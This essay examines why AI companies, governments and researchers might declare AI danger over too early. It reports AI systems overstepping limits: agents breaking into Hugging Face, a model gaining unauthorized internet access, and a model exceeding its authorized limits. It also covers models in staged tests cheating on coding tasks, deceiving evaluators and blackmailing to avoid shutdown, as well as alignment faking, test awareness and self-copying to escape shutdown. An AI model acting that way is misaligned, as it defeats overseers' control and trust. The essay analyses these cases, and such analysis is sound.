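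Each six months of delay costs the firm $6 billion, but the first six months would cut its expected loss by only $2.5 billion, so it releases the model at once. If delay cost society the same amount, the best release date for society would be two and a half years away, because until then each further six months prevents more than $6 billion of expected harm. But customers would lose from the delay too. If they and the firm together lost $60 billion every six months, the best date for society would be a year away. The gap between the firm's date and society's therefore depends heavily on how useful the model is, but the firm's date is earlier in both cases.

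One objection is that executives have more to lose than money, since a catastrophe that killed everybody would kill them and their families too. This restrains executives who believe in the danger, but it only makes them count their own deaths and those of people close to them, which is still far less than the whole loss. Another objection is that many shareholders own pieces of hundreds of companies. A pension fund that lost most of its portfolio in a catastrophe would lose far more than the value of its AI shares, so it should want the AI company to be more careful than the company's own financial interests would require. But the fund may not have enough votes to insist, particularly where founders keep control.

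The cap also makes no difference to smaller accidents. A firm worth $1 trillion could pay for $10 billion of damage in full, but it would have to do so only if someone could trace the damage to the firm and win in court. If the firm expects that to happen one time in five, it will treat $10 billion of damage as an expected cost of $2 billion.

### Safe enough to sell

A company learns quickly whether customers find its product safe. If a model gives harmful advice in one conversation out of a thousand, users will see the problem on the first day and complain. But a model that would help cause a catastrophe in one conversation out of ten billion could sell well for a long time without anybody noticing.

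Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, argues that making an AI system safe enough to sell may take much less work, and a different kind of work, than making sure it carries no hidden risk of global catastrophe. A well-meaning company might train its models thoroughly against unhelpful and dangerous behaviour and earn good profits from them. But ruling out a catastrophe might take methods that customers never ask for, such as examining a model's internal workings for signs of deception, or having AI systems check one another so that no single one needs to be trustworthy. Watching how a model behaves in ordinary use might not reveal the worst dangers.

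Commercial pressure therefore produces real safety work and evidence, but mostly about the first kind of safety. A company can point to millions of satisfied users and falling rates of bad answers, and invite listeners to conclude that its systems are safe in general. The two kinds of safety do sometimes overlap. A model that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a possible danger, and a method that fixes the everyday failure may help with the rare one. Karnofsky allows that alignment may turn out to be fairly easy. He also thinks that if the danger is low, showing this would be valuable, because careful developers could then move ahead with more confidence.

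### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small example of how a company decides that a danger is under control. In July, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. In the first pause, which followed, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

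The second pause began in September, after a research model got limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, used teams of agents to test its defences, and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that training restarted 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September.

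On 22 October, the day before that announcement, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, and that they said they had not verified the fixes. That statement concerned only the weaknesses they had found themselves, and the newspaper mentions no outside check of the repairs OpenAI made before it resumed training.

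OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again. The public learned of the restart 22 days late, so anyone who thought the repairs inadequate had no chance to say so beforehand. The restart is weak evidence that the danger was under control, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the company had fixed the problem properly in 11 days or had set its dates by its own gains and losses.

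Some of OpenAI's conduct counts in its favour. It stopped twice in three months, though no law required it to, and lost time to competitors as a result. It also disclosed that its test agents had escaped their restricted environments, which is unflattering for a company whose business depends on trust. But it disclosed this after training had resumed, when the admission could no longer delay the restart.

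### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that companies don't always announce safety early. It had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026. In September it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the decision as an example of the company's safety requirements slowing its releases.

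The company had a finished model and strong competitors. It probably could have claimed that its safeguards were sufficient, and few outsiders could have contradicted it quickly. Its refusal to make that claim went against its commercial interest, which is a reason to think the refusal was sincere.

The decision is less useful for predicting what OpenAI would do if safety and sales conflicted. Businesses don't want to give their files and passwords to an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the model may have failed the commercial standard as well as the stricter one. OpenAI was also under investigation at the time, so an accident with a new model would have been unusually damaging. Its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on sale. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that showed only faint signs of a catastrophic flaw.

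### When reputation restrains a company

An accident hurts a company more if the company has just promised that nothing would go wrong. Customers who had accepted the risk might forgive the accident, but those who relied on the promise will conclude that the company either lied or didn't understand its own product, and they will doubt its other promises.

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, ran newspaper advertisements in 2023 presenting its cars as safer than human drivers. That October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The injured woman's claim was a small part of what the episode cost. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year, after spending billions of dollars on it. Competition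 and slow progress also contributed to that decision, so the whole loss can't be blamed on the accident or Cruise's handling of it.

Reputation can make a company more careful about accidents than the law alone would. If an accident that does $2 billion of damage would also drive away customers worth $100 billion, the company has a strong reason to prevent it. But reputation is part of a company's value, so the firm's $1 trillion value in the earlier illustration already includes it. Since a catastrophe would wipe out that whole value, fear for its reputation adds nothing to the firm's $5 billion expected loss. Such fear restrains companies most when an accident is obviously their fault and small enough to survive, and least for the worst disasters.

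The risk to a company's reputation is a weaker restraint when customers blame the whole industry for an accident. If one developer's accident would frighten people away from all AI, that developer bears only part of the resulting losses, and careful developers lose business too. A company may also consider a false all-clear worthwhile if it expects a year of extra sales before anyone discovers that it was false, especially if the company might not survive the year without those sales.

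### When competition overrides it

Anthropic's experience suggests that competition can strongly influence even a company that has built its reputation on caution. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

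Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research at the frontier. This argument assumes that AI is still dangerous, so it is not an all-clear.

The argument may well be correct. If competitors would carry on and be less careful, a developer that paused alone would give up a lot for little gain in safety. The argument's weakness is that every developer can use it, and each has a commercial reason to see itself as more responsible than the rest. If they all reason this way, nobody pauses, even if every one of them would prefer that they all did.

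A company has the most to gain from an early all-clear when rivals are close behind, when it has already committed money that only growth can repay, and when any harm would come late or fall mostly on people who are not its customers. Competitive pressure is then most likely to outweigh concern for its reputation. The company may not need to give an all-clear, though, if it can persuade people that stopping would be pointless unless its rivals stopped too.

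## What do governments gain from an early all-clear?

Leaders who announce early that AI danger has passed can take credit for dealing with it, and they avoid the cost and conflict of regulating. Investment may arrive sooner, which helps them most before an election. Their government also has one less reason to hold back in its competition with a rival state.

### Credit, conflict, growth and rivalry

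The first gain is usually called credit claiming, a term from the political scientist David Mayhew's 1974 book *Congress: The Electoral Connection*. Politicians try to persuade voters that they personally brought about something good. Voters can't easily tell what removed a danger like AI, or whether anything did, so a leader can claim credit for an all-clear after doing very little.

An early all-clear would spare a government the hard work of regulating frontier AI, which includes hiring people who understand the models, deciding which risks are acceptable and enforcing those decisions against very rich companies. The government may also be divided. In September 2026 an industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried within the Trump administration, but that most of the administration wanted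 to accelerate. An all-clear would settle that disagreement without anyone having to defend taking the risk.

Part of the economic gain comes from construction, which adds to national output while it is under way. Suppose a restraint on AI delayed $90 billion of data-centre building from an election year to the next. In a $30 trillion economy, that would cut election-year output by 0.3%, or less if much of the money would have gone on imported chips. A government whose economy was growing at 2% would notice that loss.

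Rivalry with another state gives leaders a reason to move fast even if they think AI is dangerous. Declaring an all-clear spares them from having to explain why the danger is worth risking. The government gains most if its own citizens believe the all-clear and its rival doesn't, because the rival would speed up too if it thought the danger had passed. An all-clear can also spoil negotiations. During Trump's visit to Beijing in spring 2026, his administration signalled interest in agreeing AI guardrails with China. Asking China to accept such limits is awkward when the US president has called the danger a hoax.

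### Benefits before the election, harm after it

Lifting a restraint can bring benefits within months, while the harm may take years to arrive. Suppose a president lifts one a year before an election, creating a 2% chance of disaster in each of the next ten years. Companies start building at once, so the president can campaign on the new investment. The chance of disaster is about 18% over the ten years but only 2% before the vote, so nearly nine-tenths of the risk comes after the election. Even if the president wins and serves another four years, almost half of the risk comes after they leave office.

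The incentive is weaker for a president who cannot run again, such as Trump. He may still care about his party's results and his own reputation, and a disaster under a successor might damage both. But voters would have to connect the disaster to a decision that a former president made years earlier.

### What voters reward

Natural disasters provide some evidence on whether voters reward leaders for protecting them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied more than 3,000 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided federal disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there in the three years before the election.

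Some counties always flood more or vote more heavily for one party, so the analysis compared each county with itself over time. It also controlled for national swings, disaster damage and the previous vote.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. The estimate was slightly below zero, and the upper end of its margin of error was only about 15% of the effect for relief.

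Voters ignored preparedness even though it worked. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These figures are uncertain. The margin of error on the first runs from under $2 to about $13, and further projects would probably achieve less than the average if the government had already done the most urgent ones. Still, federal spending moved heavily towards relief, as these figures for the three years before each election show:

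| Election | Relief per person | Preparedness per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The preparedness column leaves out grants made to fire departments after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those grants mostly concerned terrorism, and including them would raise the 2004 figure to $3.55.

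The study found that it mattered who received the money. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Protection from an AI catastrophe would be shared by everyone, so it may be an especially poor way to win votes. The study found little evidence that short memories explained how people voted, since spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years. Voters also did not seem to be crediting the wrong president, because they ignored even the projects that one administration had started and finished.

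The study is limited as evidence about an all-clear because it examined spending rather than announcements. Its data also come from one country and from hazards that voters already knew well, and it didn't measure media coverage. It supports the claim that leaders get little reward for prevention, but it doesn't show that voters would reward a leader for declaring a danger over.

### Taking credit for something that didn't happen

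To know what an AI safeguard, like a levee, is worth, voters would have to know how bad things would have been without it. If a mandatory test keeps a dangerous model off the market, the public sees a delayed product and no disaster. Opponents of the test can say there was never going to be a disaster, and its supporters may be unable to prove them wrong.

A politician who declares that AI danger has passed can claim the absence of a disaster as an achievement and tie it to a specific date and law. This works just as well for a politician who was merely lucky, because the public sees the same quiet years whether or not the policy worked.

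An early all-clear also makes further protection harder to fund. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. Concern faded without anyone declaring the city safe, and an official all-clear could make it fade faster.

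Politicians may do better to make prevention visible while it continues. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was about 1.9 points more favourable in the counties that took part than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, because those counties may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, a leader could win credit for protecting people from AI without declaring the danger over.

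### Vance and Sacks in 2025

In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His arguments were about growth and competition. He said that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and that countries would not win the future of AI by worrying about safety. He did not claim that the danger had passed, had never existed or was under control, and he offered no technical evidence about it.

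In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks offered evidence against a rapid take-off, the scenario in which one self-improving model leaves the rest behind. His post, as reprinted by Marginal Revolution, rests on several premises, some of which have held up better than others.

Sacks began by observing that the leading models had similar abilities and kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off. No company had left the others behind by late 2026 either, but by then the leading companies were using their most advanced models to train new ones, the process that is supposed to cause a take-off. This had barely begun when Sacks wrote in August 2025. A take-off by then was unlikely whether or not one was possible later, so his observation is only weak evidence against the theory.

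Sacks also thought that models were becoming more specialized, with different strengths in areas such as coding and mathematics. This looks less convincing now. In December 2026 US security agencies warned that the newest models' ability to solve hard mathematical problems had implications for encryption, which means an improvement in one field had created a risk in another. Models can still have different strengths, but that doesn't make them much safer if a broadly capable model can be dangerous in several ways.

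Another premise was that competition among five major American companies would prevent any one of them from gaining total control. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, were all still competing in December 2026. Competition makes domination by one company less likely, but it does not stop a company from losing control of its own system, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sacks also worried that corporate and state power would merge and lead to censorship. In their December statement, the agencies praised an "unprecedented level of partnership" between the administration and AI companies. Cooperation on security is not censorship, but the administration and the companies had moved closer together.

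Sacks expected open-source models, which anyone can download, to provide 80–90% of the capability of the best models at 10–20% of the cost. If he is right, that could still be a reason for alarm, because dangerous abilities may spread quickly and no developer can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, expected advanced AI hacking abilities to become widely available within a year. According to CyberScoop, they expected this despite AI companies' efforts to restrict access.

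The premise that has held up least well is that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed constant prompting and checking. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break out of their restricted environment and attack another company, although in one sense people still set the goal, since they had given the agents the test they were working on.

The remaining points in the post are about which companies will make money from AI and whether people will lose their jobs. They have little to do with catastrophe.

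Sacks cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. He therefore gave readers something to watch for, which most all-clears don't. But his caveats cover only the balance between companies, not misuse or loss of control, the hazards that worried officials most in 2026. His claim that one danger was never real was reasonable on the evidence he had, but it gave no good reason to relax about AI in general.

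### Trump in September 2026

In September 2026, President Trump claimed both that AI danger was a hoax and that it was under control. These claims are inconsistent, because there would be no need to control a danger that was not real.

The only technical basis he offered for the second claim was "a little gear" that would stop the machines. The government may have had such a device in mind. In June, Trump had ordered a framework for overseeing the release of the most advanced models, and its details are classified. But the federal "kill switch" under public discussion was only a proposal in the Frontier Act, a bill on which the White House had not formally commented.

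Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, explained that switching off an AI system might fail because the system is software and could copy itself to other computers first. Nobody has shown that a current model could escape permanently this way. But a government that relies on an off switch would need to show that it could reach every copy, and Trump gave no reason to think it could.

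When reporters asked about the speed of AI progress, he said his concern was what would happen "if we don't win in AI".

### The reassurance about encryption

The White House's reassurance of 3 December 2026 was much narrower. Encryption protects private messages, bank payments and military secrets by scrambling them. Quantum computers are still experimental but may one day break much of the encryption now in use, so governments are moving to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist them. On 30 November Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind some of these methods. The company said the result had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in that kind of mathematics.

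Two days later the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. They disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent AI advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. CNA reported that the White House repeated this assessment on 3 December, after officials met companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord.

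The NSA issued its own notice on the same day as the joint statement. The agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. It urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum methods.

Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the two statements were about different questions. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them years later, once the technology exists, so information that must stay secret for decades may be at risk even if nobody can break the encryption today. The reassurance is worded carefully enough to allow for this, since a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few systems, or widespread in a year's time.

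The statement therefore claims that a hazard is limited for now. The agencies used the statement to argue for faster protection, so it is hardly an all-clear. It could still help the government by preventing panic among banks and their customers.

The agencies published no technical basis for their assessment, though outside experts have supplied some for Anthropic's result. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a Cornell cryptographer in the group that reviewed it, said the attack would take an unrealistic amount of computing power, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. But Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's research, and that the NSA spoke of discoveries by more than one company. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive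 of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his firm had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" and could not yet give all the details.

Secrecy may be reasonable, since the details could help attackers, but it means the public has to take the assessment on trust. The White House added little by repeating the assessment, because it did not make a new one.

### Lighter rules without an all-clear

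Governments elsewhere have argued for lighter or later AI rules without saying that the danger is low. In an October 2023 speech, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most extreme and unlikely case, humanity could lose control of it completely. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because he wanted to encourage innovation and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced an institute to test advanced models.

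In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business, but it did not argue that the systems had become safer.

A government can therefore get some of the benefits of an all-clear by saying that it knows too little about AI to regulate it, that regulation would cost too much, or that it needs more time. These reasons leave it more room to change its mind. Sunak's reason for waiting becomes weaker as scientists learn more about AI, whereas a leader who has called the danger a hoax has to admit a mistake before regulating.

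### Fear of blame and new powers

Governments also have reasons to be cautious. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians try harder to avoid blame than to win credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. An official who had declared AI safe shortly before a disaster would be easy to blame. After Hurricane Katrina, the federal government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party still lost heavily in the next two national elections. Those losses had other causes too, but the relief spending did not prevent them.

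Fear of blame can even lead governments to take too many precautions. Healy and Malhotra suggest this may have happened with airport security after the 2001 attacks. Every passenger could see the checks, and the attacks had made the danger vivid. By contrast, few people have seen an AI catastrophe or would notice a safety test inside a company's offices.

Blame can also encourage the wrong kind of protection. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the agency's growing focus on relief came partly from criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The critics had concentrated on the agency's failure to help victims afterwards. Most coverage of Hurricane Katrina also focused on the bungled response. A leader who learned from this would prepare an impressive emergency response to an AI disaster but might still oppose restraints that could prevent one, and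 nobody would be left to blame that leader if the disaster caused human extinction.

Emergencies can bring governments new powers, and some US agencies now depend on AI danger for part of their work. The NSA says its Super Intelligence Security Center helped issue guidance in October 2026 on handling incidents during AI training and testing. That month Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In June, officials from the NSA and CISA had signed the Five Eyes statement, which warned of the coming change in hacking: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

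Different parts of a government therefore have different interests in announcing that the danger has passed. Elected leaders who want growth gain from reassurance, while security agencies may gain budgets and authority from a continuing danger. The US record in 2026 fits this pattern only roughly. The president gave reassurances and the agencies mostly gave warnings, but one of the most worried officials ran the Treasury, whose main concern is the economy.

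An all-clear from a security agency would therefore be better evidence than one from a president, if the agency was free to reach its own conclusion. December's joint statement is hard to judge by this standard. Two security agencies signed it, which makes it more credible, but so did the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the Executive Office of the President.

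## Why might researchers sincerely believe too early that the danger is over?

Researchers may sincerely believe that the danger is over before the evidence is good enough, because an all-clear can prove them right. A sceptic would like to hear that the danger was never real, and a safety researcher who has spent years on the problem would like to hear that the methods worked.

AI systems mostly do what people ask, and no catastrophe has happened. This can seem to vindicate both people who think the danger was never real and people who think safety work removed it, and people can easily slide from one view to the other. In the newsletter essay *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, SE Gyges (2026) wrote that getting AI to follow instructions turned out not to be a hard problem, or perhaps was no longer hard because the work on it had succeeded. Gyges does not choose between these explanations, although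 safety work could stop only if the danger was never real.

### Does alignment now look easy?

Alignment went better in 2025 than some researchers had feared. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was worried early that year because developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. The resulting models cheated on coding tests, deceived evaluators and, in staged scenarios, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Leike described his worries in an internal memo, but in January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that the memo had been too pessimistic.

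His main evidence came from automated auditing. One AI model puts another into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A third model judges the result. Anthropic's models did better in September 2025 than in May, and better again in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Simple remedies, such as extra training examples, nearly eliminated the kind of misbehaviour seen in the blackmail scenarios.

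A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts. Leike's team removed a set of training data that had made one model more likely to notice tests, and the finished model noticed them less and behaved better. His best guess was that test awareness explained little of the improvement.

Leike's optimism about the future also depends on his argument that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They can check its work because the field is their own, and the model can then take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. He also lists reasons for doubt: researchers can still understand what today's models produce, which may not be true of later ones; his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks whose answers are hard to score; and AI progress may speed up too much to leave enough time.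 A reader replied that automated researchers built from one model would share its mistakes, so they could not check one another's work as independent scientists do.

Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague, had looked at much the same evidence in November 2025 and remained very worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he called most current models pretty well aligned, and said he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, over those of an average human. But he thought researchers had so far met only the easy versions of the alignment problem, in which people can read what a model did and see what was wrong with it.

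The danger that concerned Hubinger most comes from training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards a model for gathering money and influence. Enough of it might produce a system with long-term goals of its own, which would have a reason to act aligned so that nobody changed those goals. Further training would then reward the system for acting aligned without changing its goals. Early in 2024, Hubinger had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%. He saw little reason to relax, because developers had barely begun such training. He did lower his estimate for a different danger, that a model might become misaligned just from learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%, because developers had built much larger models without seeing it.

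The main question is whether the good behaviour of today's models is good evidence about how more capable ones will behave. A reader argued on the Alignment Forum that it is, because the way developers build AI has shown that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimization. This is a fair objection to anyone who expected every capable system to be ruthless, but a weaker one to Hubinger's main worry, which is about a kind of training that had hardly started.

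Gyges makes a simpler argument that goes further. Gyges argues that people can unplug an AI, which needs vast amounts of electricity and constant maintenance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been told to hack and merely hacked the wrong target. Gyges also argues that smarter models are better at working out what people want, and that there had been only one big incident, in July, with none since because companies now watch their systems.

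The point about smarter models is true of most everyday requests, but a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Four months without a big incident is also a short time, and that period included OpenAI's second pause in September. Gyges is more persuasive on electricity and maintenance, since no current system could keep a data centre running without people.

If the methods did work, publicizing their success too widely could raise the risk again by making people try less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He estimates that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

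### What researchers stand to gain

A researcher at an AI company has a salary that depends on the company's growth, and often owns part of the company. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the combined stake of the company's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. A new restraint that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper.

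Individual gains vary widely around the average. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million once they could claim it all, while recent hires have gained far less. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports one model-based estimate that 5,100 employees held more than $1 million each. Another firm counted only shares that people already fully owned and put the number at about 2,800 current and former employees.

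Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 results, so more than half of a typical stake stays tied to the share price for longer. Leaving can also be expensive. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they would give up.

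Outside researchers may own no shares in a developer but still need its permission to study an unreleased model. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had not shared its latest model with security bodies outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Nothing suggests that this was a punishment, but a researcher who hopes for future access has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

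Status matters even to people with no money at stake. Gyges has no obvious income from AI companies and calls them dangerous, mainly because of surveillance and their growing power. But Gyges's essay also describes many people in the industry as members of a cult, so admitting that AI might escape control would mean admitting that those people were partly right. Safety researchers have status at stake too, because solving alignment would be the greatest achievement of their careers.

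It can be hard to tell whether a person's view serves their commercial interests. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, doubts that self-improving AI will lead to an "intelligence explosion", because he expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear. Olson notes in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Replit uses Anthropic's models in its product. Masad gains if nobody restricts those models, but telling customers that AI agents won't become much better than humans is poor advertising for Replit.

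People with large financial stakes don't always stay silent either. Weinberg reports that some early Anthropic employees signed the July letter asking for international safeguards. One of them, Nicholas Joseph, was responsible for training the company's models.

### How a wish becomes a belief

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it favours a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The standard account is a 1990 review by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. Kunda argued that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would convince a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't. But wanting the conclusion influences how they build the case, so they end up with a biased belief and sincerely feel they have been objective.

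The bias can enter when people first search their memories and the available facts for reasons. Someone who hopes a model is safe will think first of the tests it passed, and then examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, who were not at risk of the disease.

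People's wishes also affect when they stop looking for evidence. In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a paper strip that supposedly tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency by changing colour. The strip never changed colour. People who believed an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer to accept the result than those who believed it meant good news, and more of them repeated the test.

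Rerunning a safety test until a model passes can greatly weaken the evidence that the pass provides. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes a noisy test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. A researcher who is 50% sure a model is safe should become 75% sure after a pass on a single run. Now suppose the researcher accepts any pass but suspects a fault in the test after each failure, and runs it up to three times. An unsafe model will then pass at least once 66% of the time, and a safe one almost always will. A pass now justifies being only 60% sure, but the researcher still feels 75% sure. Checking the equipment after a surprising failure is normal scientific practice, but the researcher makes a mistake by never checking it after a pass.

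Leike's essay shows how a researcher can resist believing too early that the danger is over. He wanted the audit results to be real, but he still looked for a way they might be misleading.

### The motorcyclist and the driver

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues measured the bias in dollars. They gave pairs of people the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and earned a bonus if the guess was close. If the two failed to settle, the judge's award decided the payment and both paid legal costs.

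The experimenters changed only when people learned which side they were on.

| Players learned their role | Gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the file | about $18,600 | 28% |
| After reading the file | about $6,900 | 6% |

Everyone read the same material and had a reason to predict the judge's decision accurately. People who knew their role before reading expected the judge to side with them, and this bias cost them real money when talks failed. It seems to have developed mostly while they were reading. This is a concern for company researchers, who know who employs them long before they see any test results.

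Telling players about the bias did not help by itself, because they expected to find it in their opponent. In a later experiment, the researchers also asked each player to list the weaknesses of their own case, and the share of failed negotiations fell from 35% to 4%.

The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars and a role that lasted about an hour. An AI researcher's stake is much larger, but so is the penalty for a serious mistake, and scientists have colleagues who criticise their work. The results show that even a small personal stake is enough to bias a judgement, but not how large the bias would be at an AI company.

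### When a company pays for the study

Medicine offers better evidence about professionals. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review combined 75 earlier papers to compare manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding.

Sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as independently funded ones (margin of error 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The figure for side effects was too uncertain to show whether the two groups differed.

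The sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often, but the studies did about as well as the rest on most standard measures of quality, and somewhat better at keeping doctors and patients from knowing who had received which treatment. Reviewers who check only whether a study followed the rules may therefore miss the bias, since a sponsor can influence the choice of rival drug, the dose or the decision to publish. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly. They found that the sponsor's own drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-funded trials, although the drugs cannot all be better than one another.

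Some of the difference may not come from bias, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. A ratio of about 1.3 is also far too small to make sponsored research worthless. AI developers may have more room for bias than drug companies, whose trial designs a regulator sees in advance. Anthropic's staff designed, ran and reported the audits that Leike relies on. But he rated a competitor's model as highly as his own company's best, which someone trying to flatter an employer would be unlikely to do.

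### How denial spreads through a group

Colleagues in some groups reinforce one another's mistakes instead of catching them. The economist Roland Bénabou models how this happens in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, people working on a shared project can either face bad news about it or ignore it. Ignoring it spares them worry now but leads them to make worse decisions. How attractive denial is to each member depends on what the others do.

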